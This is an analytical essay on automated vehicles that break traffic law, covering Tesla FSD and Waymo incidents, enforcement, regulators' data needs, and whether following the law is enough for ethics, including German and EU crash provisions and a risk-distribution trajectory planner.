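NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 into traffic violations by Tesla cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD). In these cars, FSD is a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise, and that person remains legally responsible for obeying traffic law. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries, among about 2.9 million vehicles.

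| Alleged violation | Owners' complaints | Reports under NHTSA's crash-reporting order | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering or turning towards opposing traffic | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some reports belong to more than one category, and most are owners' allegations. By December, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 reports filed under its crash-reporting order and 4 media reports.

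Software that runs a red light may have failed to detect the light, or may have detected it and planned the wrong response. Some complaints alleged that the car displayed the wrong signal. In other cases, the car stopped completely and then drove into the intersection while the light was still red. The software could have mistaken another lane's green light for its own. Several incidents occurred at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a local problem with the layout or the map. Tesla has since acted to correct the problem there. The published reports do not identify the cause, but a deliberate choice to run red lights seems unlikely.

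Speeding is harder to classify. *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (Woodard, 2026) reports a November 2026 study in which FSD overtook bicycles, exceeded speed limits and misidentified road signs. Misidentifying a sign is a perception error that could cause speeding, but a car can also speed because its designers allow a margin over the limit or because it learned from people who speed. Overtaking a bicycle may be lawful, depending on the road and the space the car leaves.

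NHTSA is also reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis speed in active school zones (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). The agency puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. The software might lack the school-zone limit, fail to recognise when it is in force, or treat it as a limit it may exceed, and it is not possible to tell which from the petition alone.

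Jian and colleagues think automated cars break the law mainly because most models learn to drive from data and never encode traffic law explicitly. This could explain speeding that a model learned from its data, but not Waymo's recall, where the software had the relevant rule and gave another one priority.

### Cars in the way of emergency crews

In July 2026 the US Department of Transportation urged developers to stop their vehicles interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances. It warned that a vehicle which "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public", as quoted in Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that as many as five Waymos had blocked crews heading to an active shooting in Austin.

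These incidents raise problems for both sides of the argument. Stopping is the cautious response when the software does not understand a scene, but it can be unlawful and dangerous if an ambulance needs the road. Moving aside may require the car to cross a solid line or mount a kerb. The EU group cites mounting a kerb to let an emergency vehicle pass as an example of an ethically acceptable breach, while the UK Highway Code tells drivers to avoid it.

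Waymo's recall report shows that its software had features for making way, so the company had not forgotten the duty. The cars may have failed to recognise the emergency, found no lawful way out, or waited for remote help, but the cause is not clear from the published accounts. A developer who responds by giving "make way" a higher priority must also check that the change does not bring back the school-bus fault.

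### Penalties for a car without a driver

When a supervised Tesla runs a red light, the police can fine the person in the driver's seat, even if that person did not choose to run it. Tesla may learn nothing from the ticket unless the driver complains. Jian and colleagues report that drivers in a trial of FSD in China also risked penalty points.

A robotaxi has no driver to fine, so the Austin school district sent $300 tickets to Waymo. Tickets for all 19 incidents in the district's first count would have cost $5,700, too little to influence a company of Waymo's size. The cameras on the buses were more useful because they showed where and when each violation happened. They also help explain why this offence is so well documented, while no similar camera records how often a robotaxi follows too closely.

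California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, created a separate procedure. Since July 2026, police there can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a car with no driver appears to break a traffic law. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls its permit. The notice carries no fine, so its effect depends on how the department responds. Its main advantage is that it reaches both the manufacturer, which can change the software, and a regulator that can look for patterns across the fleet.

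Such notices are still a slow and incomplete form of feedback. An officer can report that a car crossed a line, but finding out why requires the company's logs. Waymo found its first known school-bus incident of this kind through its own monitoring, and the incident led to no citation. Its engineers identified the fault in October after noticing that such events had become more frequent. Outside enforcement probably matters most when a company does not look for a violation or does not consider it serious.

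### Data that would settle the question

Regulators need to know the reason for each violation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla for much of the necessary data. For every alleged crash, it requests a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including what the system perceived, whether that perception was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the system planned to do. If the system correctly detected a red light and still planned to go, the fault lies in its rules or their priorities, whereas mistaking the red light for green is a perception fault.

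The letter also requests the miles driven with FSD on and with it off. Counts of violations mean little without such figures, and the best denominator is the number of opportunities to commit each violation, such as how many stopped school buses or red lights the cars encountered. Researchers could then compare the cars with human drivers in the same places.

Little of this is public. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much anyone can learn from heavily redacted federal records. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) complained of "dangerous gaps" in the agency's data collection.

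None of these records would show whether a small departure from the rules makes traffic safer. To test that, researchers would have to compare similar cars on the same roads, some obeying every limit and others matching the speed of traffic within a fixed margin. They would count collisions, dangerous overtaking by other drivers and delays.

Comparing strictly compliant cars with cars allowed to break the letter of the law would take a long time if only collisions were counted. Suppose the strictly compliant cars are hit from behind once every 500,000 miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in that rate, each group would need to drive about 175 million miles. Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week in October 2025, and at that pace it would take more than three years to cover the miles for both groups. If near misses were 20 times as common, counting them instead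 would take about nine weeks, provided that they are a good guide to collisions.

A company could not lawfully run this test on its own, because half of its cars would be speeding on purpose. A legislature or regulator with the necessary power would have to grant an exemption, choose the roads and set the margin. Researchers could study the case of the double-parked van more easily, because they could compare places where the traffic code lets drivers cross the line with places where it doesn't.

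## Whether law is a sufficient source of ethics

A legislature that decides how far automated cars may exceed the speed limit is making an ethical choice as well as a legal one, because it is also deciding how much danger pedestrians should bear so that other people can travel faster. Some researchers think legislators and courts have already made nearly all such choices about driving, so a developer who follows the law has little to add. Others think a car could obey every law and still treat people badly.

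### Driving as a social contract

D'Amato and colleagues describe driving as a social contract in which people accept the danger of sharing the road because everyone else on it owes them a duty of care. Legislators and judges have worked out the terms over more than a century. D'Amato and colleagues adopt a version of contract theory in which the only ethical requirement is to follow legal duties, so a car that reliably meets those duties also meets its ethical obligations.

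Relying on law has a practical attraction because philosophers do not agree on an alternative. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*, cites a survey of professional philosophers in which 68% would divert it, 8% would not, and the rest were undecided in some way. A company that programmed its cars according to one of these views would impose it on people who had never accepted it, whereas voters can at least replace the legislators who make the law.

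D'Amato and colleagues also appeal to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who argued in 1985 against violating one person's rights to produce a better total outcome. Her article supports them less than it seems to, because in it she also accepted that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. A car that swerves towards one person to spare five seems very similar. Thomson did not withdraw her view of the bystander case until 2008.

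Prakken, who studied Dutch traffic law, thinks that legal and ethical requirements for automated cars almost completely coincide, because both serve safety and efficiency. Where a detailed rule gives a bad result, the wider law often has an exception, such as necessity. This argument is persuasive for most driving. But safety and efficiency give no reason to choose between two ways of driving that cause the same number of injuries and the same delays, even if one injures mostly passengers and the other mostly pedestrians.

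### What liability rewards

Casey thinks the law will shape the cars whether or not it is good ethics. He starts from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's observation in 1897 that a bad man who cares nothing for ethics still wants to avoid paying damages and going to jail. Casey expects profit-maximising companies to design their cars to minimise liability for similar reasons. If so, philosophers who advise engineers are talking to the wrong people, and citizens who want ethical cars should change the law so that the ethical design is also the cheapest.

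Bad press can put pressure on companies, as liability does. In October 2016 a Mercedes-Benz executive implied that the company's future cars would save their passengers even if that meant killing pedestrians. After a few days of bad press, and without any court ruling, the company said that reporters had misquoted the executive and that it aimed to make all road users as safe as possible.

Liability can also reward the wrong design. In the United States, damages for a death often depend partly on the victim's lost earnings, so a planner that minimised expected damages could hit a retired person to avoid a young surgeon. And the penalties may be too small to influence design, as with Waymo's school-bus tickets. Casey's prediction is therefore a reason to look for gaps in the law, but it does not show that the law is sufficient.

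### Laws written for human reflexes

Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, argues that some driving decisions require more than applying traffic law and plotting a safe path. A driver who swerves in panic and kills someone will probably not be prosecuted, because there was no time to think, but a programmer who makes the same choice a year in advance does not have that excuse.

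Many court decisions about emergencies show what courts excuse in human drivers, which may be a poor guide to how engineers should design self-driving cars. In one case, a driver swerved at night to avoid a deer and hit another car. The Dutch Supreme Court held that the driver could not be expected to accept a real risk of serious injury. A developer who designed a car to follow this ruling would build one that steers into other road users to protect its passengers.

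*How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) argues that showing a person is not culpable under German criminal law does not settle whether the law should require a machine to do the same thing. Its example comes from the lawyer Hans Welzel, who in 1951 imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car away from a full passenger train and kills three workers. Welzel wanted to show that the official is not culpable.

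The law leaves some decisions to the driver. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2017), in *Autonomous Driving*, gives the example of a yellow light, where a human driver can decide on the spot whether to stop. An algorithm produces a definite result for each situation, so the developer has to make that choice in advance.

If the law is accused of requiring too little, its defenders can answer that the duty of care depends on the circumstances. Reasonable care from an engineer with months to think and plenty of data is surely more than reasonable care from a startled driver. This is a good answer, but it still relies on ethics, because deciding what is reasonable is partly a moral judgement.

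### Lawful driving that leaves others worse off

Lin also describes a car that has stopped at a junction while children cross in front of it. A pickup truck is about to hit the car from behind, which might give the passenger whiplash. The car turns right to get out of the way, and the truck hits the children.

The planner requirements of D'Amato and colleagues do not clearly forbid this turn. They prevent the car from getting too close to other people, but here the truck does the harm. A jury might find that due care towards the children included staying put, but drivers do not normally have a duty to act as a barrier. The case is rare, but most people would want the car to stay, and a developer who looked only at the traffic code would have no reason to make it do so.

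A more common complaint is that the law divides risk unfairly. A higher speed limit in a city saves drivers time, while pedestrians bear much of the extra danger. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that the risk a person faces should depend on how vulnerable they are, whether they took it voluntarily, and whether they consented. A child walking to school, unlike a passenger, did not choose to be exposed to risk from the car.

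D'Amato and colleagues propose that developers who object to a traffic rule should raise the objection with the regulator. This is the right procedure for a developer who wants to break a rule. It is less relevant to a developer who wants to do more than the rule requires, for example by having cars drive below the speed limit past a school, since this is usually lawful already.

If the law defined a car's entire ethical duty, that duty would change when the car crossed a border. This is no problem for conventions such as which side of the road to drive on. But a car entering a country with weaker legal protection for cyclists could take less care around them without doing anything wrong, which is hard to accept when the cyclists are just as easy to injure.

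### Duties in an unavoidable crash

The duty-based view gives a clear answer for many unavoidable crashes. A car may not breach its duty to one person in order to spare others, no matter how many. Gerdes argues in the Stanford HAI interview that manufacturers need some answer, because a car will do something in such a crash even if nobody designed its response.

Lin's most difficult example shows a drawback of this answer. On a narrow cliff road, a bus with 28 children comes round a bend partly in the car's lane. The car can brake and hit the bus, or drive off the cliff and kill its only passenger. If each of the 30 people in the two vehicles has a one-in-three chance of dying in the collision, braking leads to ten expected deaths and driving off the cliff leads to one. A planner that minimised expected deaths would choose the cliff whenever each person's risk of dying in the collision was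 above one in 30.

The duty-based planner would brake, because the bus created the conflict and every plan must end in a safe state. Gerdes thinks people would find it unpalatable for cars to sacrifice their passengers, and Lin worries about a car doing so without the passenger's knowledge or consent. These are serious reasons, but accepting them means accepting nine more expected deaths in this case.

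The duty-based view is less clear when two people are already in the car's path. In another of Lin's examples, a car will kill an eight-year-old girl if it swerves left, a woman of 80 if it swerves right, and both if it goes straight. The principles do not rank the girl and the woman. The view also has the car resolve a conflict with whoever created it, which seems fairer when that person is a reckless driver than when it is a small child chasing a ball.

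### The German and EU provisions

German legislators addressed unavoidable harm in 2021, in section 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act. A self-driving car must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. When some harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and rank human life highest. When danger to human life is unavoidable, the system may not weigh people by their personal characteristics.

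The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains similar rules for approving fully automated vehicles. It also says that the car must not put the lives of people inside it ahead of the lives of people outside, and that it should take account of road users' vulnerability. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March but left these points unchanged. It added a stricter rule for automated valet parking, under which a car travelling at no more than 30 km/h must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path.

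These provisions rule out the worst designs, including the one that the Mercedes executive seemed to describe. In Lin's example, they forbid the car to choose between the girl and the woman by age, but they do not say how it should choose. They also leave open whether a car may hit one person to spare three, because the number of people is not a personal characteristic. Kirchmair criticises the German act for leaving this open and argues that the state's duty to protect life gives a prominent role to minimising harm, possibly even to counting lives. D'Amato and colleagues would forbid the car to base its choice on the number of lives.

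### Checking these provisions by machine

An examiner could test parts of these provisions automatically, but each test depends on a decision that the text leaves open.

| Provision | Possible test | Decision still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Human life has the highest priority | Compare the planner's penalties for injury, damage and delay | How small a risk to life is acceptable for the sake of travel |
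| No weighing by personal characteristics | Replay a crash with only a person's age or sex changed | Whether a helmet or a small body counts |
| People outside are not subordinated to people inside | Compare the weights on passengers' and other people's risks | Whether people outside may receive more protection |
| Vulnerability should be taken into account | Replay a scene with a cyclist in place of a car | How much more room or weight the cyclist gets |

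The ban on personal characteristics is the easiest to test. If two simulated scenes s and s′ differ only in a person's age, the planner should produce the same trajectory in both, so τ(s) = τ(s′). But children are more likely than adults to run into the road, so a careful car should slow down earlier for a child. The examiner therefore has to limit the test to scenes where the crash is already unavoidable and the person is moving in the same way in both.

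Lin's motorcyclist example is a harder case. A car must hit one of two riders, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Taking vulnerability into account favours hitting the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. This penalises that rider for being careful, and might encourage others to ride without a helmet. If a helmet counts as a personal characteristic, the car is not allowed to consider it at all. The regulation does not specify which reading is correct.

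A program also cannot apply "highest priority" literally, because a planner that ranked any reduction in the risk to life above any amount of progress would never drive. Someone has to choose a level of risk below which the car may keep driving, and neither provision sets one.

### Distributing risk among road users

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that makes such choices explicit. It is meant to follow the recommendations of the EU expert group and to work in both ordinary traffic and dilemmas.

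The planner generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk to each road user for each one. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, which is scored from 0 to 1. The harm depends on the road users' masses and speeds, the angle and area of impact, and whether a vehicle protects the person. It ignores age, gender and damage to property. For instance, if a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 80 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the planner calculates that the pedestrian's speed suddenly changes by 9.5 m/s and the car's by only 0.5 m/s.

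The planner rejects trajectories above a maximum acceptable risk unless there is no alternative. It then compares the rest using four principles:

- **Bayes:** keep the average risk low.
- **Equality:** keep the differences between people's risks small.
- **Maximin:** keep the worst possible harm to anyone low, however unlikely it is.
- **Responsibility:** give less weight to the risk of people who caused the danger, but never ignore them. Drivers of motor vehicles always bear some responsibility because their vehicles bring more danger to the road.

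The planner multiplies the cost from each of the first three by a weight, adds the results, and subtracts the responsibility term. In normal driving it also adds costs for comfort and slow progress, but if every trajectory exceeds the maximum risk, it considers only risk.

As published, the Bayes and responsibility terms together can reward the planner for endangering a road user who is partly responsible. Geisslinger and colleagues say their design prevents this. The Bayes term divides the total risk by the number of road users, but the responsibility term does not. With three road users, one of whom is half responsible, that person's risk is weighted by 1/3 − 1/2, which is negative. Dividing both terms by the number of road users would fix this.

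The researchers tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish planner, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They weighted the ethical planner's principles equally. Among the 100 highest risks, the car faced about as much risk with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, but other road users faced much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

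The simulated crashes give weaker support, because total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. They also left out the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users did not react to the car. The test shows that a planner can shift estimated risk away from vulnerable people while adding little risk for its passengers, but it does not yet show that fewer vulnerable people would be hurt.

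### One emergency, two planners

Geisslinger and colleagues did not compare their planner with a duty-based one, but an example shows where the two would differ. A pedestrian steps out in front of a car while another car approaches in the opposite lane. If the car brakes in its lane, there is a 90% chance of hitting the pedestrian, with a harm of 0.5. If it swerves, it misses the pedestrian but has a 10% chance of hitting the oncoming car, with a harm of 0.3 to each car's occupant. Suppose both plans exceed the maximum acceptable risk, and each principle has a weight of 1.

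| | Brake in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's risk | 0.45 | 0 |
| Oncoming driver's risk | 0 | 0.03 |
| Passenger's risk | 0 | 0.03 |
| Bayes cost (average risk) | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Equality cost (average difference) | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Maximin cost (worst harm) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.95 | 0.34 |

The risk-distribution planner swerves. With the corrected formula, it would swerve even if the pedestrian were almost entirely responsible, because that responsibility would lower the total for braking only to about 0.80. The duty-based planner brakes because swerving would bring the car too close to the oncoming driver.

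Gerdes's objection that crashes are too hard to predict is weak in this example, because the true risk of swerving would have to be 7.5 times the estimate for the two plans to have the same average risk. The objection is much stronger when the plans' estimated risks are close.

The planners also differ in ordinary traffic, and this difference probably matters more because it comes up all the time. Suppose a car passes between a cyclist and a lorry, with room to spare on both sides. A duty-based planner may take any position that keeps the required distance from each. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner would move towards the lorry, because a collision would hurt the cyclist much more. Both planners act lawfully here, so a manufacturer could combine the two approaches by treating the duties as hard constraints and distributing the remaining risk fairly. This seems better than either approach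 alone, though the combined planner would still brake in the emergency above.

Neither planner handles the case of the truck and the children, because both account only for collisions with their own car. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users when it minimises risk. To protect the children, a planner would also have to predict how its own car's movements change the danger from other drivers.

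### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Developers could test Gerdes's doubt about prediction by comparing the risks their cars estimate with the collisions and near misses that follow. If events with an estimated risk of 1% happened about 1% of the time, the practical objection to weighing risks would be much weaker. Researchers could also run duty-based and risk-distribution planners on the same scenarios, with simulated people who react, and count injuries in each group.

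Other claims are about how people and companies behave. Geisslinger and colleagues fear that pedestrians will step out in front of cars they know will stop. Researchers could look for this in cities with robotaxis. Casey's prediction implies that manufacturers will change their designs when liability rules change, which researchers could test by comparing software before and after a reform.

People's values differ on whether a car may expose an uninvolved driver to a small risk to save a pedestrian from a large one, whether five deaths are worse than one in a way that justifies choosing the one death, and whether careless people have a weaker claim to protection. Even perfect predictions would not settle these disagreements.

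Geisslinger and colleagues want society to choose the weights, and plan to begin by studying users' preferences. Such studies can show what people want, but passengers have an interest in their own safety, and the weights matter most to people outside the car. It would be better for a legislature to choose them, because pedestrians and cyclists can vote too.
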